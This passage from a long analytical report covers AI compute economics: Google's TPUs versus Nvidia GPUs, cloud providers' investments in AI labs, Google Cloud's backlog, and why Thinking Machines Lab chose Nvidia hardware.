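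Parekh wrote that OpenAI "said" it planned to buy the chips, which overstates the evidence. An earlier episode is another reason for caution. In June 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs, which Parekh and others treated as a breakthrough for Google. OpenAI then told Reuters that it was only testing some TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale.

The new plan is more believable than the old one. Google now supplies TPUs outside its own cloud, including through Oracle, so OpenAI could run them in other data centres. OpenAI and Google had also grown closer. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that its models would be available through Google Cloud, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026). OpenAI also has people who know the hardware, including Richard Ho, who leads its chip team and used to work on TPUs at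 Google.

Ho's team has designed its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom, and OpenAI planned to start using it late in 2026. A TPU order would be one of several ways for OpenAI to reduce its reliance on Nvidia. If OpenAI goes through with the 12 gigawatts, Nvidia would remain its main supplier for years, even with a very large TPU order.

### Why suppliers invest in their customers

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom have provided or promised money to a lab that agreed to buy from them. Usually, the provider buys shares in the lab, and the lab signs a compute commitment worth several times the investment. The provider then adds the commitment to its backlog and builds data centres to fulfil it. If the lab succeeds, the provider profits from both the shares and the contract.

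A successful lab can make money for its cloud provider through shares and sales fees, as well as by buying computing power. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, when its stake was worth about $74 billion on paper. Anthropic was then valued at $380 billion, and its valuation has since risen to $965 billion. Cloud providers also sell Claude to their own customers for a fee, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

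Critics call this circular financing too, but for the largest contracts the provider's money covers only a fraction of the bill:

| Deal | Provider's new investment, including conditional money | Lab's minimum or announced spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | $30 billion | $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $25 billion | $110 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5 billion | $44.9 billion | 11% |
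| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |

Google's initial $10 billion would cover about seven months of Anthropic's average minimum payments. The labs have to get most of the money from customers, lenders and other investors. The criticism applies more to a young lab such as SSI, which has no revenue.

Broadcom's credit is more plainly circular. If Anthropic used all of it, Broadcom would receive promises to pay $42 billion in rent instead of cash. Broadcom would then depend on Anthropic's future success to collect money it had, in effect, already charged.

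Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic come with conditions. Amazon pays out as Anthropic's computing capacity grows, so Anthropic gets the money roughly when its bills are due. Google can delay some of its payments if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which protects Google but could hold back money when Anthropic needs it most. The agreements also limit both investors' influence. They cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap, and most of the shares they hold carry no vote.

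### Two ways to avoid depending on one supplier

Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Trainium, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and has written software that assigns jobs to them. According to Forlini, the company said this took "years of significant investment", but that it lowers costs and reduces its dependence on any one supplier. If Google raised its prices, Anthropic could move some work to Amazon's chips, within the limits of what it had already promised to buy.

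For most of 2025, OpenAI spread its work across more clouds, adding Oracle, Amazon and Google to Microsoft, but stayed mainly on Nvidia hardware, which all four could supply. This was quicker than switching chips because its software needed few changes. OpenAI had more sellers to choose from, but they all had to buy from Nvidia. It later committed to Amazon's Trainium chips on a large scale, and its own chip and the reported TPU purchase would give it further alternatives to Nvidia.

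Thinking Machines Lab now gets Nvidia GPUs from two cloud providers, which puts it roughly where OpenAI was in 2025. Anthropic's approach would be hard for it to copy, because much of the cost of supporting another chip goes to engineering work that doesn't shrink with the size of the lab. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 1% saving would come to about $400 million a year, enough to pay for a large team of specialists. The same percentage would save $10 million for a lab that spends $1 billion a year.

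Anthropic's suppliers still have considerable power over it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with it in AI models and need chips for their own. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from its orders. It has reduced this risk by using all three, plus SpaceX, and by leasing more equipment through Anthropic Direct. But most of the leased machines are TPUs, so Anthropic will depend more on Google's chip designs than on its data centres.

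## Why Google sells Nvidia systems as well as TPUs

Google introduced two new TPUs at its April 2026 conference and announced the same week that Thinking Machines Lab would use more Nvidia machines. Google says it earns more from a TPU than from a GPU, but in April it had few new TPUs to spare and many potential customers who wanted GPUs.

### What customers could use in April 2026

Ironwood was Google's newest available TPU. Google had presented it a year earlier at the same event, according to Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026). Customers were already using Ironwood for both training and inference.

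The new generation splits those jobs between two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, though developers also train smaller models on the 8i. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* that a pod of 8t chips has three times the performance of the previous generation, and that the 8i has three times as much SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself.

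Google's Nvidia systems included A4X Max, which Google Cloud had described as "now shipping in production". Google also planned to offer Vera Rubin machines, called A5X, later in the year. StorageReview reported that Google's design could connect up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site.

| System | Chip designer | Chips in one closely linked group | Main use | When customers could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
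| Ironwood | Google | 9,216 | Training and inference | From late 2025 |
| A4X Max (GB300) | Nvidia | 72 | Training and inference | Already in use by April 2026 |
| TPU 8t | Google | 9,600 | Training | Later in 2026 |
| TPU 8i | Google | 1,152 | Inference and RL | Later in 2026 |
| A5X (Vera Rubin) | Nvidia | 72 | Training and inference | Later in 2026 |

The TPU 8i, the Google chip best suited to the reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines Lab does, wasn't ready. A lab that needed a large cluster immediately therefore had to choose between Ironwood, A4X Max and older machines.

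In November 2026, Google announced two more TPUs, bringing the number it had announced in a year to four (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

### What Google saves with its own chip

Nvidia's gross margin has been around 75% in recent years. At that margin, a rack that Nvidia sells for $4 million costs about $1 million to make, and a cloud provider has to recover the full $4 million from its customers. Google avoids much of this mark-up by designing its own chips, but it still has to pay for the design work and for help from partners such as Broadcom and MediaTek, which also make a profit.

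Kurian has made the same argument in public. In Berman's interview *Google Cloud CEO* (2026), he said that a company reselling other firms' chips pays more when supply is short, while Google's costs "remain attractive" because it controls the chip. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report, he also said that Google pays less of its revenue to suppliers such as Nvidia because it owns both chips and models.

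The closest thing to a published comparison is a remark Kurian made at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud CEO* that Google's AI servers pay back their cost in less than two years on average, and that its own chips take half as long as GPUs. Liu (2026) concluded in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year* that TPU servers pay for themselves in under a year. But Liu reached that figure by halving the average for all servers, whereas Kurian compared TPUs with GPUs.

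Kurian's figures are consistent with a TPU payback time of anything up to nearly two years, depending on how Google splits its spending between GPUs and TPUs. Suppose it spends $100 on GPU servers that take three years to pay back and $100 on TPU servers that take a year and a half. The GPUs bring in about $33 a year and the TPUs about $67. Together they return $100 a year on $200, which is an average of two years. If TPUs made up 80% of the spending, the average would still be two years with payback times of 3.6 years for GPUs and 1.8 years for TPUs.

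Payback time also differs from profit margin. TPU servers could pay back faster because they cost less, Google keeps them busier or customers pay more for what runs on them. It isn't clear whether Kurian's figure includes the cost of chip design or data center buildings. Alphabet publishes one operating profit for all of Google Cloud, so outsiders can't calculate separate margins for TPUs and GPUs.

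There is better evidence about value for customers. In April, according to AI Directory, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that Google had not put its chips through independent tests. In September, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) provided the first outside results for Ironwood. With both companies' chips using eight-bit numbers, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, so each token cost up to a third less.

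That is a large advantage, but the headline result comes from one model answering single requests. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) says that many TPU customers wanted results for agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. The eight-bit comparison also leaves out the four-bit arithmetic that Thinking Machines Lab now uses on its GB300 racks, and the results came five months after the lab signed its contract.

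### What a GPU customer brings

Even if TPUs are more profitable, Google's profit from offering only TPUs would depend on how many customers would accept them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab plans to spend $1 billion a year on compute, and that Google would keep $200 million of it from renting GPUs or $400 million from renting TPUs. If Google refused to offer GPUs, it would earn more only if more than half of such labs switched to TPUs. The rest would rent the same Nvidia racks from Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, and Google would earn nothing from them.

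Google would also lose those labs' other spending. Thinking Machines Lab uses Google's storage, its Spanner database and its service for managing clusters. Kurian described a similar effect with companies that build agents on Google's Gemini models. They buy compute for the agent's tasks, storage for its memory and a database for the information it needs, according to Haranas. Google hasn't said how much a typical AI lab spends on such services compared with chip rental, but chips probably account for most of the bill for a lab training large models.

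Google Cloud gave a simpler reason in April, writing that it works with Nvidia because customers have different workloads and "one size doesn't fit all." Kurian had earlier told Fortune (2025) that 95% of large companies use more than one cloud provider, and that Google lets customers combine TPUs with Nvidia's GPUs. A company that already runs Nvidia software on another cloud can bring it to Google with little extra work. AI News noted that OpenAI has done this for large-scale inference.

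The invented example assumes that Google has room for every customer. In practice, power and data-centre space are limited, so a GPU rack may displace a TPU rack that would have earned more. But if Google runs short of TPUs before it runs short of space, Nvidia's chips let it serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

Kurian's statements suggest that TPUs were in short supply. In an interview that Berman published less than a week before Google announced the Thinking Machines Lab agreement, Kurian said Google had "more demand than we can possibly meet" from other AI labs. Google also needs TPUs for Gemini and has promised a large number to Anthropic. Renting TPUs to Thinking Machines Lab might have left fewer for these uses, whereas Nvidia GPUs added to Google's total supply of chips. Kurian told Stratechery that it was "overly simplistic" to think that giving compute to one part of the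 business always means taking it from another, but he was talking partly about TPUs that customers buy and house themselves, which don't use Google's money or buildings. His objection is weaker for machines in Google's own data centres.

Google rents TPUs to competitors despite the shortage. When Berman asked why it didn't keep them, Kurian replied that Google has to make money to pay for its investments. Outside customers also make the chips cheaper for Google. It gets better terms from suppliers by ordering more, and it can rent out chips at night, when fewer people use its chatbot and search engine.

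### Google Cloud's results and its backlog

Selling both kinds of chip has coincided with very fast growth. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, at $30.7 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, Xinhua reported. Its operating margin was

$11.12 billion ÷ $30.71 billion ≈ 36%,

up from about 24% a year before. TPUs may have contributed to the improvement, but Google Cloud also sells office software, security products and access to Gemini, some of which may have higher margins than chip rental.

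Sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth, according to Haranas. These sales can make growth look faster than rentals alone would, because a company can usually record most of a machine's price on delivery, while rent comes in over several years. Kurian said growth was still very strong without these sales but didn't give a figure.

Alphabet is spending more cash on data centres than its operations bring in. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after this spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares.

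In April, Kurian said Google Cloud accounted for about half of Alphabet's capital spending. Half of the third quarter's spending would be nearly $26 billion, more than twice the division's operating income. That income can still look healthy because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use.

Google is relying on its backlog to justify this spending. The backlog was $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*) and had passed $500 billion by the second quarter of 2026 (财联社, *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？*, 2026). The most recent figure, for the third quarter, is 3.7 trillion (王, *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*, 2026). This is almost certainly in yuan, which would be roughly $530 billion to $550 billion.

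Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists commitments of $1.08 trillion that stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These commitments are about twice the backlog, although Alphabet also has advertising income to pay for them.

A large part of the backlog comes from one lab. Anthropic's October prospectus gave its minimum spending with Google Cloud as $114.5 billion. If the backlog was $540 billion and included the whole amount, Anthropic's share was

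$114.5 billion ÷ $540 billion ≈ 21%.

If Google supplied all of Anthropic's later TPU capacity, worth up to $150 billion, and had already counted it in its backlog, the share would be close to half. Google probably hasn't counted it, because companies normally leave contracts without a fixed price out of their backlog.

Adding other labs would raise the total, but the value of OpenAI's contract with Google Cloud is not public. Google had nine of the ten largest AI labs as customers in September 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian Details AI Infrastructure Leadership* (2025). A handful of labs probably account for at least a quarter of the backlog, and perhaps much more.

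Thinking Machines Lab adds little to that concentration, since even a $10 billion contract would be less than 2% of the backlog. Having a group of young labs as customers gives Google some protection if Anthropic's growth slows, but not much, because a fall in demand for AI would probably hurt all of them.

Kurian said in September that five-year commitments made up most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts. If a server does pay back its cost in two years, Google recovers its money even if it loses the customer in the third. GPUs take longer than average to pay back their cost, so a young lab that rents them has to survive longer before Google breaks even.

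### Renting Nvidia chips from SpaceX

Google has even rented Nvidia chips from another company. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for the use of roughly 110,000 of them. Over those 33 months it will pay

33 × $920 million ≈ $30.4 billion.

The monthly price per chip is

$920 million ÷ 110,000 ≈ $8,360,

and with about 730 hours in a month, that comes to roughly $11.50 an hour. This is nearly four times the $3 used in earlier examples.

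The price probably covers much more than the chips. Each GPU needs a share of a CPU, memory, storage and network equipment, as well as a building, cooling, electricity, repairs and staff. Electricity accounts for little of the difference, because at three kilowatts per GPU and eight cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost only 24 cents an hour.

The short 33-month term probably explains more of the price. At $50 billion a gigawatt and three kilowatts per GPU, building a data centre costs about $150,000 for each GPU it holds. To recover all of that over the term, the owner would have to charge about $6.20 an hour per GPU. The other $5.30 would have to cover running costs, profit and any premium Google paid to get machines quickly. If the chips are an older generation, they probably cost less to install, so those other items would make up even more of the price.

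By the same estimate, building a data centre for 110,000 GPUs would have cost Google about $16.5 billion, a little over half of what it will pay in rent, and Google would have owned the machines afterwards. But it would have had to find a site with enough power and wait for the data centre to be built, while SpaceX already had data centres full of Nvidia hardware. Anthropic turned to SpaceX for similar reasons.

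Google may want the rented chips for cloud customers or for its own work. If it rents them out, it has to charge more than $11.50 an hour to make money on the chips alone. It might accept a loss on some of them to keep a customer who will later move to cheaper machines in Google's own buildings. If it uses them itself, it frees other chips for customers. Either way, TPUs didn't meet all its needs, even though Google designs them and decides who gets them. The rental began six months after the Thinking Machines Lab announcement, so it can't have supplied the lab's first machines under the April agreement.

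Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, so some of the profit on Google's rent indirectly belongs to Alphabet. As a minority shareholder, however, it would recover only a small part of what it pays. Gerut quotes an analyst, Luke Lango, who attributed Alphabet's $8.7 billion paper loss on investments in the third quarter to the SpaceX stake.

At the SpaceX price of $11.50 per GPU per hour, a $5 billion contract over four years would pay for about 12,000 GPUs, which is a rough lower limit for the size of Thinking Machines Lab's cluster. Google can probably charge a long-term customer much less for machines it bought itself, so the cluster could be several times larger.

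### TPUs outside Google's cloud

While Google was adding more Nvidia chips to its cloud, it was also offering TPUs outside it. Customers who need the chips close to their operations can now buy a TPU system and install it in their own buildings. Trading firms want the chips near the stock exchanges to save fractions of a second, Kurian told Stratechery, and national laboratories have too much experimental data to move.

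By July 2026 Google's executives were describing TPU sales as a commercial hardware business, according to Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Selling TPUs is financially attractive to a company with negative free cash flow because the buyer pays for the chip and provides the building. When Google rents out a TPU, it has to pay for both first and earn the money back later.

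Oracle also plans to offer TPUs on its cloud from 2027, and Google has made a similar agreement with Crux AI, a provider of AI infrastructure. Vahdat said in November that TPUs had "nearly 100" customers, slightly below Kurian's figure from October. Shan and colleagues name Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them. For OpenAI, they link to a job advertisement it posted for a TPU compiler engineer, but the company has been reported only to be planning a purchase.

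Google's profit from each arrangement depends on who designed the chip and who runs the cloud:

| Arrangement | Who earns the chip designer's profit | Who earns the cloud provider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| TPU in Google Cloud | Google | Google |
| Nvidia GPU in Google Cloud | Nvidia | Google |
| TPU in Oracle's cloud | Google | Oracle |
| Nvidia GPU in another company's cloud | Nvidia | The other company |

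Google does best when a lab rents TPUs from it directly. But it still makes money if the lab wants Nvidia hardware on Google's cloud or TPUs on another cloud. It makes nothing only if the lab wants Nvidia hardware on another cloud.

Wider distribution also weakens the objection that TPUs tie a customer to Google. From 2027, a lab that wrote its software for TPUs should be able to move it to Oracle if Google Cloud raises its prices, or buy TPU systems and run them itself. Kurian said the systems in other companies' data centres are identical to those in Google's, so moving should require few changes to the model code. The lab would still have to replace any Google databases and management tools it used.

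The software for TPUs is also becoming less specific to Google. Shan and colleagues report that Google is working with the developers of PyTorch and of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models on many kinds of chip. If these tools support TPUs well enough, a lab could move standard models between TPUs and GPUs without maintaining two systems.

Google would keep considerable power over TPU customers even then. Google designs every TPU, and Kurian said the chips for outside data centres come from the same global supply as the rest. If TPUs are scarce, Google can influence how many Oracle can offer. A TPU customer would depend on Google much as a GPU customer depends on Nvidia, except that Google also develops competing AI models.

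None of these alternatives was much use to Thinking Machines Lab in April 2026. Oracle's TPUs were at least eight months away, and such a young lab could not build its own data centre, so in practice a large TPU order would still have tied it to Google's cloud.

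## Four explanations for the choice of Nvidia chips

Neither Google nor Thinking Machines Lab has publicly explained why the lab took GPUs instead of TPUs. The lab's only statement in Google Cloud's announcement is from Myle Ott, who praises speed, reliability and automatic repairs but does not compare the two kinds of chip. The lab does not appear to have addressed the question since.

Four explanations are plausible: moving software to TPUs takes work, Nvidia had invested in the lab, Google may have had few TPUs to spare, and Nvidia's chips make it easier to change cloud provider. All four are hypotheses, but other labs' choices can support or weaken them. The lab had probably begun training Inkling on GB300 machines before it signed the April 2026 contract, so we need to explain both why it started on Nvidia hardware and why it stayed there when it placed a much larger order.

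### Whether TPUs would have been cheaper

If GPUs were clearly cheaper for the lab's work, that would explain most of the choice. The best outside evidence is still SemiAnalysis's September 2026 test of Ironwood, which ran Qwen 3.5 at eight-bit precision on requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Measure | Ironwood TPU | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, with each user getting 20 a second | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
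| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Implied cost of owning and running a chip, per hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Cost per million tokens, with each user getting 100 a second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

The hourly costs are derived from SemiAnalysis' figures for tokens per dollar. At the slower setting, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but only 5% more tokens per second than either. Nearly all of Ironwood's advantage in tokens per dollar therefore comes from SemiAnalysis' estimate of what the chips cost.

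Those costs apply to owners, but Thinking Machines Lab rents its chips. If Google charged the same hourly rent for an Ironwood chip as for a B200, the 50% advantage would shrink to 5%. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* finds that the advantage over the B200 grows to 77% at Google's own cost for the chip.

SemiAnalysis also tested the lab's own system, the GB300 NVL72, with separate GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers. Google's software for outside customers could not yet divide the work this way well. At moderate response times, the Nvidia racks delivered about 30% more output per dollar than Ironwood, even with the TPU counted at Google's internal cost. SemiAnalysis expects better software to close that gap. Nvidia also kept its lead in four-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood has no hardware for.

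SemiAnalysis does not say who paid for the runs. Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning the TPU software for this model, so the TPU results reflect expert help that an ordinary customer might not get.

In an older test, Artificial Analysis found that running Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, cost $5.13 per million tokens on Google's TPU v6e and $1.06 on Nvidia's H100 at rental prices, according to Aigazine. Aigazine does not say who paid for that test either. The v6e is the generation before Ironwood, so the result is weak evidence about the newer chip, but rental prices are the right basis for a lab that rents.

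Neither test covers training, which was a large part of what the lab wanted the machines for. In April 2026 the lab didn't have the Ironwood results either. It could reasonably have doubted that TPUs would save money, though it had no strong public evidence that they would cost more.

There was also little doubt that TPUs could do the job. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that the two models they considered the best at the time, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3, ran mostly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

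### What moving to TPUs involves

With Google's newest software, a team moving a PyTorch program to TPUs begins by changing the device name in the code from "cuda" to "tpu", but most of the work is in making the program run fast. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) says the program should run after the name change, but not at full speed, because its programmers probably chose the model's dimensions, and how to split the model among chips, to suit GPUs.

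The attention step compares lists of numbers whose length engineers call the head dimension. Ironwood's grid is 256 cells wide. A model with a head dimension of 64 can use at most

64 ÷ 256 = 25%

of the grid for this step, and one with a head dimension of 128 can use half. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller tiles and lose very little in either case. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses 64, SemiAnalysis notes. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *TorchTPU*, advise designing models with 128 or 256 instead. That is easy advice to follow for a new model, but a lab can't simply change the dimensions of one it has already trained.

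Varying text lengths are another problem, because Google's compiler, XLA, compiles a program for matrices of a particular size. When the size changes, it may have to compile the program again while the chips sit idle. Programmers can avoid this by padding every text to one of a few standard lengths, but if they pad a 5,000-token text to 8,000, three-eighths of the tokens the chip processes are filler. This would be a nuisance for Thinking Machines Lab, whose RL attempts vary greatly in length and whose Tinker customers send batches of all sizes.

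The next task is tuning kernels by hand, where small choices matter a lot. In one case SemiAnalysis describes, Google's engineers changed how much data an attention kernel processed at a time, and a small model generated tokens 49% faster. SemiAnalysis estimates that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU takes weeks to prepare for serving. Other models need new kernels before they can run as well on a TPU as on a GPU. For training, the team also has to handle the backward pass and check that the model learns equally well on both chips, since small numerical differences can build up over a long run.

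The engineers' pay is probably the smaller part of the bill. Suppose 20 engineers, each costing $1 million a year, spend six months on the move:

20 × $1 million × 0.5 = $10 million.

If the lab spends $1 billion a year on compute and TPUs cut that by 20%, the savings would cover the cost of switching in less than three weeks. But 20 engineers were a sixth of the lab's staff in March 2026. Inkling took less than nine months to develop, so a three-month delay would have made the project at least a third longer. The lab had yet to release its first model, so it had good reason to avoid that delay.

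### How ready Google's PyTorch software was

Google has tried several times to make PyTorch work well on TPUs. Its first compiled version, PyTorch/XLA, appeared in 2020. According to Simpson, it made programmers mark which parts of their code to compile, took a long time to compile them, and couldn't run a program line by line, as PyTorch usually does. A later tool translated PyTorch into JAX. The serving program vLLM used it to run PyTorch models on TPUs without changing the models' code, although SemiAnalysis says the translation caused many problems.

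In mid-2025, Google started TorchTPU, which skips the translation into JAX, and developed it with Meta. On 7 April 2026, two weeks before Google announced the Thinking Machines Lab contract, Basile and colleagues described a system that already handled common distributed training methods. They also listed the remaining work: public code, full support for changing text lengths, tests on complete pods, and close integration with vLLM and the training program TorchTitan.

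RL needs both generation and training, so a lab that relied on those two programs would have had to wait or do the integration itself. Thinking Machines Lab may well use its own programs instead, but then it would have had to adapt them to a system that was still changing.

In May, PyTorch's documentation still described TorchTPU as unreleased. It remained in private testing in early September, according to SemiAnalysis' *TorchTPU*, and Google and Meta published the code on 20 October. By then the developers had used it to run the 5,000 models most downloaded from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, without modifying them. Simpson adds that some of Google Cloud's largest customers were using TorchTPU in production for training and inference.

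Google tested TorchTPU on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, and by its own figures, training Qwen3-8B used as much as 52% of the chips' theoretical speed, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That is better than the 40% assumed earlier for GPUs. But Qwen3-8B has less than 1% of Inkling's parameters and isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so training it avoids the hardest problems of dividing a large model among chips.

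Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Mirendil are stronger counterexamples to the software explanation than Anthropic is. Both are young labs that used TPUs before Google released TorchTPU. Anthropic uses a mix of chips, but it has far more money and staff to support them than Thinking Machines does.

The difference between these two companies and Thinking Machines Lab may be experience. Ilya Sutskever and both of Mirendil's founders had worked at Google. Murati came from OpenAI, which built nearly all its main models on Nvidia GPUs, as 财联社 notes, and the lab later hired one of PyTorch's creators.

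Ineffable Intelligence doesn't fit this pattern, because David Silver came from Google DeepMind and still chose GPUs. The kind of model the company is developing may have influenced that choice. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, and a lab that expects to depart from standard language models has more use for a flexible chip.

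### Models that run on customers' hardware

Thinking Machines Lab also has to consider which chips its users have. It said it released Inkling's weights "so that people can make it their own". Many of those people will use Nvidia hardware, and Inkling's instructions list only Nvidia GPUs. By developing on the same hardware, the lab can find faults before its users do and avoid writing a second set of kernels for them.

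TPU users had fewer options. The serving program SGLang supported models from several families on TPUs, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Inkling was not on the list that LMSYS (2026) published two weeks after the model's release, though the list may have been incomplete.

But a lab can train a model on one chip and release it to run on another. Google trains its open-weight Gemma models on TPUs, and many people run them on GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab needs some Nvidia GPUs to test and serve its models, but that need doesn't explain why it would train on them or plan for a gigawatt of them.

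The lab's use of NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, is a stronger link between training and hardware. Inkling 2 Small relied on four-bit training, which Ironwood can't speed up. That may help explain why the lab stays with Nvidia, though it probably adopted the format partly because it already had the chips.

### Nvidia's investment and the joint design work

Nvidia's investment in the lab could have influenced the choice. The money helps the lab pay for compute, and Nvidia could make an investment conditional on using its chips or give a company it partly owns earlier access to new ones. Neither Nvidia nor the lab has disclosed any such condition.

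An investment from Nvidia isn't enough to explain the choice, because several labs with Nvidia's backing have used TPUs or reportedly plan to. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the largest outside customer for TPUs. It had reportedly invested in SSI by April 2025, when SSI was mainly using TPUs. The Information reported that OpenAI, which it described as backed by Nvidia, plans to buy TPUs, although Bloomberg wrote that the terms weren't final.

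Owning a stake in Thinking Machines Lab doesn't guarantee a chipmaker the lab's business. AMD is a shareholder, and no large order for its chips has been announced either.

SSI's move to Vera Rubin is the best evidence for the investment explanation, because SSI said Nvidia's money made the expansion possible. An investment may influence a lab's choice of chips much more if it is large enough to pay for the next cluster. The size of Nvidia's March investment in Thinking Machines Lab is unknown, so it isn't clear how much it could have influenced the lab's choice.

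The lab was probably already training on GB300 machines before the March 2026 partnership, so the partnership can't be why it started using them. Nvidia's seed investment came early enough to influence the choice, but the lab's founders already knew Nvidia's chips from OpenAI and may have chosen them anyway.

The joint design work that Thinking Machines Lab announced in March probably matters more for the future. The lab's engineers would have to rewrite every routine they tune for Nvidia's chips if they moved to TPUs, so the partnership makes the software explanation stronger each year.

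### How many TPUs Google could spare

Perhaps the lab would have accepted TPUs, but Google had too few to spare after supplying Gemini and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's 2025 order of a million or more TPUs includes about 400,000 purchased and about 600,000 rented through Google Cloud.

Mirendil's start on old v5p chips fits a shortage. SSI's TPU deal fits too, since it came before Anthropic placed its huge orders.

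Still, Thinking Machines Lab would have needed relatively few TPUs. The earlier estimate of at least 12,000 GPUs for a $5 billion contract equals 2% of the number of TPUs Anthropic is renting, and a cluster four times as large would equal 8%. Google could probably have found enough TPUs for the lab if both sides had wanted this, though perhaps not by the date the lab needed them.

Google's supply of Nvidia chips must have been tight too, since it agreed to rent so many from SpaceX. Even while TorchTPU was still an internal project, Google Cloud told Reuters that it saw "massive, accelerating demand" for both TPUs and GPUs, TechInformed reported. If both were scarce, scarcity alone can't explain why the lab got GPUs.

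A shortage of Nvidia chips is easier for Google to relieve than a shortage of TPUs, because it can rent more Nvidia chips from a company such as SpaceX, but no other company had a large stock of spare TPUs. Google may also have had enough GB300 racks in April and run short only later. Supply could therefore explain why Google was happy to sell the lab GPUs. It could explain the lab's choice only if the lab had asked for TPUs, and no sign of that has emerged.

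### Freedom to change cloud provider

The last explanation is that the lab wanted to be able to switch cloud providers. Every large cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs, but in April 2026 a lab that wanted to rent a large TPU cluster had to deal with Google.

Thinking Machines Lab used this freedom when it hired Crusoe, as OpenAI did when it spread its work over four clouds. These cases show that the freedom is useful, but not that either lab chose Nvidia to get it.

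The freedom to switch clouds also has limits. A lab that has promised Google several billion dollars can't leave just because Oracle is cheaper, and in a shortage the other clouds may have no spare GPUs. Switching clouds also doesn't help if Nvidia raises its prices. To protect itself against that, a lab needs a credible alternative to Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues argue in the subtitle of their article that labs save money on GPUs by buying TPUs.

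SSI's history suggests that choosing TPUs doesn't necessarily lock a lab in for long. SSI announced its move towards Nvidia only 15 months after its TPU deal, although outsiders don't know how much software it had to rewrite.

This explanation will be weaker once Oracle's cloud offers TPUs in 2027, but Oracle (2026) announced that plan six months after the lab's contract with Google. The choice may still be limited at first. Oracle will add the chips over several years and has not published the price, the capacity or the TPU models it will offer, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

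### Which explanations the evidence favours

The evidence best supports the software explanation for the lab's original choice. It fits the founders' background, and it fits the dates, because the lab had to start work well before TorchTPU was ready. It also explains why the lab kept using GPUs in April, when moving to TPUs would have interrupted Inkling's development. It is weaker as a general rule, given what SSI and Mirendil managed.

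Nvidia's investment probably affected the scale of the lab's plans more than its initial choice of chip. A lab with $2 billion in disclosed funding could hardly have planned for a gigawatt without a rich partner. Nvidia chips also let the lab change provider without extra work, which may have counted in their favour without being decisive. The supply explanation has the least direct evidence for this lab, but it gives Google a good reason not to have pushed TPUs.

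The four explanations are compatible, and some strengthen each other. The harder it is to rewrite software for another chip, the more a lab gains from using a chip it can rent from many providers. A shortage removes most of that benefit, because the lab can't switch when no other provider has machines available.

The lab's next large order could help show which explanations matter most. If it adds TPUs once TorchTPU has matured and Oracle offers the chips, then software, supply or the lack of other sellers probably kept it from buying them earlier. If it buys only Nvidia systems even when TPUs are plentiful and clearly cheaper for its work, Nvidia's investment and the joint design work will look more important than they do now.

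## What a long compute commitment means for a young lab

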